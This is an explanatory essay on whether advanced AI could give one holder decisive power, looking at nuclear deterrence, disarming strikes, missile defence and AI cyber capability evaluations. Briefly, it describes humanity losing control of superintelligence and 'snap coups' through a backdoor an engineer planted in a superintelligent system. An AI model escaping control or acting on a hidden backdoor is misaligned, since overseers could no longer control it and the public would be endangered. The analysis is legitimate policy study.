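# Whether Advanced AI Confers Decisive Power, and Who Should Hold It

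## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers, officials and company leaders expect that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to dominate everyone else. Some of them conclude that no private party should hold such power, so a government, or several governments together, should take control of the technology. The argument draws on computer science, nuclear strategy and political theory, and a reader can accept one part of it and reject the next.

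The idea is older than today's AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be better at designing machines, and could build a still better one. Writers now use "intelligence explosion" to mean rapid AI progress driven by AI systems improving their successors. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces the idea from Good through the science fiction author Vernor Vinge to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the idea into American policy debate with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he predicts that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence "would mean complete dominance", and he expects the American government to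 take over much of the work of building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a similar advantage but expect rivals to sabotage anyone who tries to gain it.

Politicians have taken up the theme. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. President Donald Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Recent systems have also made the question less remote. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that AI now finds so many weaknesses in important software that developers need AI to patch them in time. Bilge (2026),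 writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. In November Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year, because AI is speeding up research.

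### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions differ in strictness. Rendall and colleagues require performance at the level of the most competent people on most cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require that level in every cognitive domain. OpenAI's charter requires autonomy as well as skill, so a system that answered every question brilliantly but could not carry out a long project alone would not qualify.

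Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice.

The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for claims about power. AGI amounts to an enormous supply of skilled labour, and a large country already has a great deal of that. Aschenbrenner bases his military predictions on superintelligence. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, to make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. Evidence that AGI is close therefore supports his predictions only if superintelligence follows soon after, or if enough AGI would do the same work.

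### Nuclear deterrence

Any claim that AI will bring domination has to account for nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say it was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. The threat deters only if a country could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. While both sides have it, a country that strikes first would bring about its own destruction.

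For this argument, whether a state's nuclear weapons would survive an attack matters more than how many it has. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe how states protect their forces. The United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so an attacker would have to defeat all three at once. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China move some of their missiles around on large trucks.

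Lalwani names three ways to take a second strike away from a rival. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, in a disarming strike. It could disable nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors and networks that detect attacks and decide on and transmit launch orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back. Pimpale adds that deterrence also requires the victim's leaders to be willing to retaliate and the attacker to mind the damage; a dictator who cares nothing for citizens' lives is hard to deter by threatening them. If an AI system left the rival's second strike and both of these conditions intact, retaliation would deter its use as it deters a nuclear first strike.

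### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and in other respects, sufficient to enable whoever holds the AI "to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar, because the advantage has to work against every rival, including several acting together, and has to let the holder rule, not just win a war.

Later authors have adjusted the definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds duration, requiring that the holder be able to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Pimpale adds a political condition, that the holder have both the ability and the plausible will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. On this test, the same weapon can be decisive for one holder and useless to another.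 A pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity might suit a terrorist group, but no democratic government could consider using it. All these versions require a lead large enough for the holder to impose its will on all rivals.

A country can have a huge lead over a rival without having decisive power over it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet, as Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview, the United States has limited leverage over Russia. Russia can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation or a nuclear accident over any issue that matters enough to it. Bargaining between nuclear powers then depends on which side cares more and will take the greater risk, and the richer side has no automatic advantage there. Nuclear powers can still pressure or even fight each other, but there is a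 limit to what one can demand of another, particularly over its territory or the survival of its government. A country that used AI to multiply its economy several times over might face the same limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly." Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its adversaries in most respects while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. Their examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would also upend the nuclear balance and let the state that held it decide its rivals' fate.

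Besides nuclear weapons, another obstacle to domination is that the power to destroy a state does not automatically include the power to govern it. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much the stronger party but, on this reading, failed to get the political result it wanted. Iraq is the weakest of these examples, since the 2003 invasion did remove the government, but the general point stands. AI might make a conquered state easier to govern. Aschenbrenner imagines dictators ruling through mass surveillance and millions of robotic police, and if such methods worked on a foreign population, past occupations would be a poor guide.

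### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument for public control runs as follows.

1. Some AI will give its holder a very large military, intelligence or economic edge.
2. That edge will override rivals' means of resistance, nuclear retaliation included.
3. The lead will last, and the holder will control the AI well enough to use it.
4. Such power should not belong to whoever happens to build the AI first.
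5. So one state, or many states together, must hold it.

Steps 1 to 3 are predictions, and decisive power requires all of them, so the combined claim is less likely to be true than any one prediction. If someone gives each prediction a two-in-three chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three are true is about 30 percent (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). A 30 percent chance of world domination would still deserve a great deal of attention, but strong evidence for one prediction cannot replace evidence about the others.

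*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps, which disagree about these predictions. Supporters of what the paper calls the dominance doctrine accept all of them. They reason that once AI systems do most AI research, the speed of progress will depend on the quality of the best available AI. The leader has the best AI, so it improves fastest, and even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. In their view, the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, including drone swarms, cyberattacks that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and defences against nuclear missiles. Finally, it uses this military superiority, or the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent.

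All of this assumes that the operators can keep the AI under control. Supporters of the extinction doctrine agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, which would leave the decisive advantage with the AI rather than with any government or company. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much, perhaps nearly all, of the work people do now, without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over the rest. They can accept that AI gives its holder a large economic advantage while denying that this advantage overcomes the threat of nuclear retaliation.

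Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the camps are not sharply divided and that many experts hedge. In their footnotes, for example, they quote Hendrycks and colleagues both on the overwhelming power of a state with sole possession of superintelligence and on the danger that an all-out effort to have AI improve itself would make loss of control "highly likely and the default". A person can hold both views, but the second is a strong reason to doubt that a state could use such power.

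Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also challenge this point. An intelligence explosion is supposed to give the leader a large lead, but the haste that produces the lead also raises the risk of losing control. They also doubt that a slight lead would be enough. Very advanced AI might well let its holder dominate a rival that has only today's AI, but give no decisive advantage over a rival one step behind.

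Step 4 is a moral judgement, and it currently applies to companies because they build the leading systems. Cotra says the top few firms have very similar capabilities, and warns that an intelligence explosion could make the situation extremely precarious. Amadori and colleagues worry about "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system, perhaps through a backdoor that a single engineer inserted, could subvert any existing political or military authority. Few people would defend giving someone that much power for being the first to build such a system.

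The proposals differ at step 5. Aschenbrenner favours one state, the United States, leading an alliance of democracies. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues for a programme shared by many states under multilateral oversight. Its reasoning is that nobody will recognise the moment AI becomes decisive until afterwards, so fearful rivals may attack early, and a shared programme would remove their reason to do so.

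A third group accepts that such power should not go to the first builder but denies that it should go to governments instead. They think it is dangerous for any single holder to have it, whether a company or a government. Bostrom, who supplied the vocabulary of domination, has moved partway toward this view. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI with shareholders from many countries, within a framework that governments define. Adam Thierer goes further and opposes government control of AI outright in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He notes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership.

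### From power to public control

The link between decisive power and public control is looser than it appears in the numbered argument. The case for public control does not depend on AI enabling world domination. Governments restrict uranium because misuse could kill a great many people, even though nobody could rule the world with a few kilograms of it. Hendrycks and colleagues make this comparison when they discuss terrorists who might use AI to design biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. His argument would hold even if AI posed no threat to nuclear deterrence.

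However, an argument from harm does not necessarily lead to nationalisation, in which a state takes ownership or full control of a company. Licensing or strict security rules might prevent the same harm. A government can also obtain powerful AI without owning the firm that makes it. Patell and Guest cite American awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for AI with military uses, with a ceiling of $200 million. Anyone who argues for full state ownership on grounds of harm has to explain why these lesser measures would fail.

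Even if advanced AI did confer decisive power, that would not settle the question in favour of the state. Objections to company control are not enough to justify government control. The two have to be compared, and the comparison matters more the more power is involved. Aschenbrenner himself writes that it will be difficult for anyone to resist the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush dissent. Patell and Guest add that a state's intentions can change with its personnel, or as dominance comes within reach, so a government's trustworthiness today offers limited assurance about the government that would eventually hold the power.

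In an article also published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If AGI breaks deterrence, they argue, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins, because countries will take large risks to keep their ability to strike back. This is a good reason to doubt that a national victory would make anyone safe, but it does not show that private control would be safer. A supporter of state control can reply that somebody will build the technology anyway and that an elected government is the least bad candidate.

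Sharing the power raises the same problem. Pimpale observes that a treaty creating a joint AI programme, with strong punishments for countries that defected, would itself give a decisive strategic advantage to the countries leading it. Everyone else would have the same reason to ask who could restrain those countries.

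## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed state

To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, an attacker must deal with every part of the rival's force at almost the same time. It must hit missile silos before their crews can fire. The silos' locations are known, but they can survive anything short of a near-direct hit. The attacker must also catch bombers on the ground and find both mobile launchers, which could be on any road in a very large country, and submarines, which could be almost anywhere at sea. Then it must shoot down whatever the rival launches in response. Submarines leave the least room for error because one may carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview. If even one escaped, the attacker probably couldn't achieve a meaningful victory.

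Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds two conditions. First, the attacker must strike faster than the target's leaders can decide to retaliate, or find a way to slow them down. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing back when their sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. Second, the attacker's leaders must be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons, even though a perfect strike might still kill tens of millions of people through fallout.

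A disarming strike would be easier if the victim didn't expect it. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and their bombers at airfields, and that most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. A surprise attack would therefore face only a handful of hidden targets. In a crisis, when a government has more reason to strike, the launchers disperse and more submarines go to sea, which makes the strike harder.

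### The case that AI could do it

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim in *Situational Awareness*, where he predicts that superintelligence would let its holder use better sensors to locate even the quietest submarines, send millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He draws on the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders intercepted "99%" of some 300 missiles.

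Neither example meets the standard for disarming a nuclear-armed state. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition could lose 31 tanks and still win. If a defender stopped 99 percent of 300 nuclear missiles, three would still land.

Pimpale assumes less about AI's capabilities. He imagines systems in the mid-2030s that work as fast, tireless engineers but are not necessarily superintelligent. In the longer essay, he cites a benchmark from the evaluation group METR on which 2026 AI handles hour-long tasks with 80 percent accuracy. He expects AI to complete multi-day software tasks on its own in the early 2030s if the exponential trend holds. He considers current AI poor at physical reasoning, so hardware tasks may take longer.

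Pimpale's central claim is that cost, not physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. In his illustration, the threatened state can build another missile for $1 million, while the would-be attacker needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, so the ratio is 10 to 1 against the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be 10 to 1 in the attacker's favour.

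This example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware in general about ten times cheaper. That would bring the price of an interceptor down to $1 million, and the two sides would then spend equal amounts.

The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale gives each of America's 44 existing long-range interceptors a 55 percent chance of a hit. At that rate, an attacker would have to fire six at each warhead to have a 99 percent chance of destroying it, even if each miss were independent of the others. Six interceptors at $100,000 each would still cost less than the missile. But if the missile released ten objects, a mix of warheads and convincing decoys, the attacker would need 60 interceptors costing $6 million, and the missile builder would regain the cost advantage. More accurate interceptors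 would ease this problem. Hitting the missile just after launch, before it releases anything, would also help, which is one reason Pimpale wants interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to examine whether AI could cut costs tenfold. Research and development take 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this pays for office work that AI might do. But even if AI eliminated all of this spending, production costs would remain, at 31 to 51 percent of the current total, so rockets would become only two or three times cheaper.

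To get further, AI would have to cut production costs too. Pimpale argues that it would, because engineering and testing also account for much of the price of components. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The argument is plausible for specialised equipment made in small numbers, but less persuasive for interceptors made by the tens of thousands, since mass production already spreads the engineering cost over many units. Pimpale himself calls mass production the largest technical uncertainty, because much manufacturing knowledge is never written down and AI may struggle to learn it.

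### What an attacker would build

With engineering this cheap, Pimpale expects an AI leader to pursue several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would track mobile launchers on land and search for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the ocean surface. Other satellites would use lasers to search below the surface in clear weather. Because satellites would detect a submarine only occasionally, underwater drones would have to trail it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the first attack. The interceptors resemble Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that the government abandoned over its cost.

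The United States has started on some of this. It plans to launch the first of a new group of radar satellites in 2028, and its Golden Dome missile defence programme includes interceptors in space. Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles to carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the death toll of a strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to order one.

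The scheme depends on missile defence. Pimpale concedes that no single sensor would expose every submarine and that no plausible defence would stop an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal. But a country that had already destroyed most of its rival's weapons would need to stop only a few dozen missiles, so good defences would make up for imperfect detection. He estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could build the surveillance system in two to four years and the missile defences in three to five.

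Submarines are slow to replace, which helps the attacker. Pimpale thinks that new ones would take five to seven years to enter service even if AI did almost all the design work. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, presents a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the paper stresses how uncertain the technology is, but the example shows how a weapon designed to last for decades could become obsolete before anyone could replace it.

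### Why hiding may stay easier than finding

The physical obstacles to finding submarines are severe. Winter-Levy explains that seawater blocks nearly all radio waves and radar, so navies mostly listen for them. Only low-pitched sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it on the way. Designers keep making submarines quieter while commercial shipping makes the sea noisier. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

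AI could help find missile submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. But an attacker would need a huge number of underwater drones to cover even part of the ocean, and most current drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Some would have to operate where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, examined these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

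The other side has some historical support. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that his staff "could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy agrees that the Soviets adapted slowly and were vulnerable for a time, but denies that they were ever vulnerable enough for a disarming strike. Such a strike would also have had to destroy well over a thousand Soviet missile silos.

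Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because they are large trucks that armies parade in public, and AI is good at picking out known objects in large collections of images. But they are also easy to hide, and the methods don't require advanced AI. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles, and says that in a crisis a state could attack the satellites watching it. Crews could also drive faster to enlarge the area an attacker must search.

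Missile defence interceptors have to hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within 30 minutes of launch, and decoys are much cheaper than interceptors. AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on enemy decoys, which the enemy could corrupt by staging misleading tests. Winter-Levy cites a possible American cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Pimpale prices his 100,000 orbiting interceptors at about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. The two systems differ in design, but the 175-fold gap shows how much Pimpale expects AI and cheap launches to achieve.

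Interceptors in orbit also circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far away to reach a particular launch site. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times more for a modern missile that climbs faster. At 1,600 per missile, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles fired together from one area. If faster-climbing missiles each required five times as many interceptors, the same 100,000 could stop about 12, and one submarine may carry 10 to 20 missiles. Pimpale acknowledges that a submarine firing its missiles in quick succession could exhaust the nearby interceptors, and his main answer is to build more.

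### Limits on superintelligence

Aschenbrenner could reply that these are all problems for present-day engineers, and that a superintelligence would find solutions no one has thought of. The political scientist James Fearon addresses this argument in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that sensible discussion of policy becomes impossible if we may credit AI with any power that physics allows. Even racing for such a technology would not make sense, he says, because nobody could safely trust their own government with it. He suggests asking instead what a superintelligence could not do.

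One of his answers is randomness. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI can know the result before the order goes out, because it lacks the necessary information. A navy could choose patrol routes in the same way. This would prevent an AI from predicting a submarine's course, but the submarine would still be vulnerable if a sensor detected it.

Fearon's point about testing is harder to answer. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by running it every day and correcting its faults, but a disarming strike happens once, against an opponent who is trying to spoil it. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software have to work together the first time. An AI could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions about what the opponent hides, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. Carrying out even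 a brilliant plan would also require factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree, which would give the rival time to notice and respond.

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science show that AI could not solve the sensor fusion problem that a disarming strike poses. Sensor fusion means combining reports from many sensors into one picture of what is where. The computer has to decide which radar echoes, sounds and satellite images come from the same submarine and which come from decoys or noise, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast as reports accumulate. Geist argues that, as a result, no physically possible computer could solve the problem in a useful time.

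This is probably too strong. Results of this kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest possible cases, and tend to rest on unproved assumptions about what computers can do efficiently. An attacker might need only a good approximation, or might make the problem easier by collecting better data. Winter-Levy, who shares Geist's general conclusion, says he does not know whether he would go that far.

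Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's view that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", making military deception more effective instead of making the battlefield transparent. A state could use AI to design decoys and false signals that fool the AI systems searching for its weapons. The searching state might then feel better informed while being wrong more often. This argument does not depend on computational limits.

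Fearon also questions whether stopping missiles would be enough. A state that feared a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or hide weapons on the seabed. He reports a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies cannot follow. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Pimpale is unimpressed by Poseidon because it can threaten only coasts, and he thinks defenders could detect it with sonar and sink it with ordinary torpedoes. He may be right, but an attacker would also have to be able to counter every other means of delivery.

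### The odds of a perfect strike

Even an attacker who is nearly certain to destroy any given target may fail to destroy them all. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 targets and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. On average, one target survives. If the chance for each target rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. To reduce that risk to 1 percent, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance against each target.

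Nobody could confirm such figures in advance. Even to be 95 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, and an attacker cannot practise on its rival's submarines.

Real failures would not be independent either. The same software searches for every launcher, so a decoy that fools it once may fool it everywhere. A leak that alerts one submarine crew would probably alert them all. Bad weather or a communications fault could affect many targets at once. When failures cluster like this, the chance of total success can be higher than 37 percent. In the extreme case, the attack destroys every target 99 percent of the time and none the other 1 percent, so each target still has a 99 percent chance of destruction. A leader might reasonably find a 1 percent chance of retaliation by the entire enemy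 arsenal more frightening than a larger chance of retaliation by one surviving launcher.

Missile defence improves the attacker's odds, but even a small failure rate matters when there are many warheads to stop. If one submarine survives and fires 100 warheads, a defence with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one has about a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. With a 90 percent chance, about ten get through.

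Whether ten is too many is a political question, and strategists disagree about it. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant school among academics holds that relative numbers hardly matter once some weapons are likely to get through, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. Another school, closer to long-standing American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On this view, AI could matter well before it made a perfect strike possible, because a government that expected to lose fewer cities could threaten escalation more credibly, and its rivals might give way more often.

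### Whether a weaker state could afford to respond

Pimpale and Fearon disagree most sharply about whether a state that falls behind in AI could restore nuclear deterrence. Pimpale accepts that such a state could build more silos, submarines and launchers, but expects each addition to cost more than the AI leader would spend to counter it. Fearon thinks that even without AGI, the state would have many ways to restore deterrence.

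On mobile launchers, Pimpale's own research favours Fearon. In the longer essay, he writes that a defender could put up covered roads and decoys within months, whereas he allows years for building missile defences. Decoys could also give the defender a cost advantage if the attacker cannot tell them from missiles, because a $100,000 interceptor is cheaper than a $1 million missile but ten times the price of a $10,000 decoy.

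Pimpale's illustration also holds the price of the missile at $1 million, as though AI helped only the leader. He expects Russia to use freely available models several years behind the best, and these could reduce its engineering costs too. If older AI brought the price of a single-warhead missile down to $300,000, an attacker firing six $100,000 interceptors at it would spend $600,000, again more than the missile cost.

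Pimpale reasonably replies that the attacker can adapt to countermeasures. If the defender covers its roads, the attacker can develop sensors that detect engine exhaust through the covers. The defender must then seal and ventilate its tunnels or run the launchers on electricity. Eventually it has a fixed and costly network of shelters, much like one that the United States considered and rejected for its own missiles in the 1980s. The defender has then lost the cheap and flexible force it wanted, which is a real loss, but if the launchers survive, they can still deter an attack.

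A greater danger is that the weaker state does not know it has fallen behind. Other governments can see a state launching tens of thousands of interceptors, but they cannot easily detect an AI system that finds missile launchers in existing spy satellite images. Winter-Levy concedes that such a breakthrough could leave rivals vulnerable for a time without their noticing. He says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. A very rapid intelligence explosion would favour the attacker, although its armed forces would still need time to test the new systems and learn to trust them.

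The answer may also differ from country to country. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly buy time, and that only a state with its own AI industry can use that time to strengthen its forces. On this view, the United States could probably not disarm China even with a large lead. Russia has a huge and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might hold out for a while and then decline. Smaller nuclear powers are in the weakest position because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them. This is a useful correction to Fearon, who applies his conclusion to states with nuclear forces well arranged for retaliation, a condition some smaller states may not meet.

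Countermeasures can also preserve deterrence while making it easier for an accident or a rogue officer to start a war. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to give more people the authority to launch, or to build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically if the leadership dies. A state whose missiles could not reach an attacker might even threaten to set off its whole stockpile on its own soil, hoping that the damage to the global climate would deter the attack.

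### What an AI leader gains if deterrence holds

Nuclear weapons protect only the few things a country would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. Wars of this kind stay conventional, and the side with the better conventional forces can usually expect to win. A country with a large lead in AI might therefore start more proxy wars and win more of them.

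If China were that country, Goldstein and Salib expect that the United States would lose much of its ability to use force abroad. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It could still deter an invasion of its own territory, so Americans would lose significant influence but would not be conquered. Countries that rely on American protection and have no nuclear weapons would be at much greater risk.

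Resolve counts for more than wealth when nuclear-armed states confront each other over vital interests, as the limits of American leverage over Russia show. Fearon compares such a confrontation to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Before nuclear weapons, the bigger and stronger side could expect to win a war however much the other side cared. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet it can deter an invasion without a powerful ally. Despite its advantage in wealth and weapons, America has not persuaded the Kim government to give up its nuclear programme.

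The boundary between vital and lesser interests is not fixed, though, and a state that leads in AI could try to exploit this. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a strategy of small steps, none of which seems worth a nuclear war. The leading state might build overwhelming conventional forces around a disputed territory, use propaganda to convince the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless, and damage the rival's industry with attacks that are hard to trace. Each concession would make the next demand harder to refuse. The strategy is dangerous because nobody can be sure which demand would provoke nuclear war. That may depend on the rival leader's pride or fear of losing power. To use the strategy safely, a government would need AI that could predict or manipulate the decisions of a few frightened people, who might have AI advisers of their own.

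## Whether AI hacking could disable nuclear command or financial systems

An attacker that cannot find all of a rival's submarines could instead try to stop the order to fire from reaching them. Hacking might do this without destroying any weapons. It might also shut down the rival's banks and payment systems, which would let the attacker make demands without firing a missile. Both plans depend on how well AI can break into computers that skilled people are defending.

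### What AI has shown in hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had missed, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

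Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to help them repair flaws before attackers could find them. In October it moved these members into a broader programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

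The defenders' head start was short. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that by 30 April testers had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already on general release.

Those testers work for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates the most capable AI models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that ends in control of a whole company network and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten.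 In February, the institute had estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either trend predicted.

These early ranges were easy targets in some respects, because they contained deliberate weaknesses and nobody was defending them. The institute then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which followed many standard security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra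 succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, at a typical cost of $429.

The result still falls short of a real attack on a well-defended target. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A nuclear command network would presumably be at least as hard to hack as those challenges.

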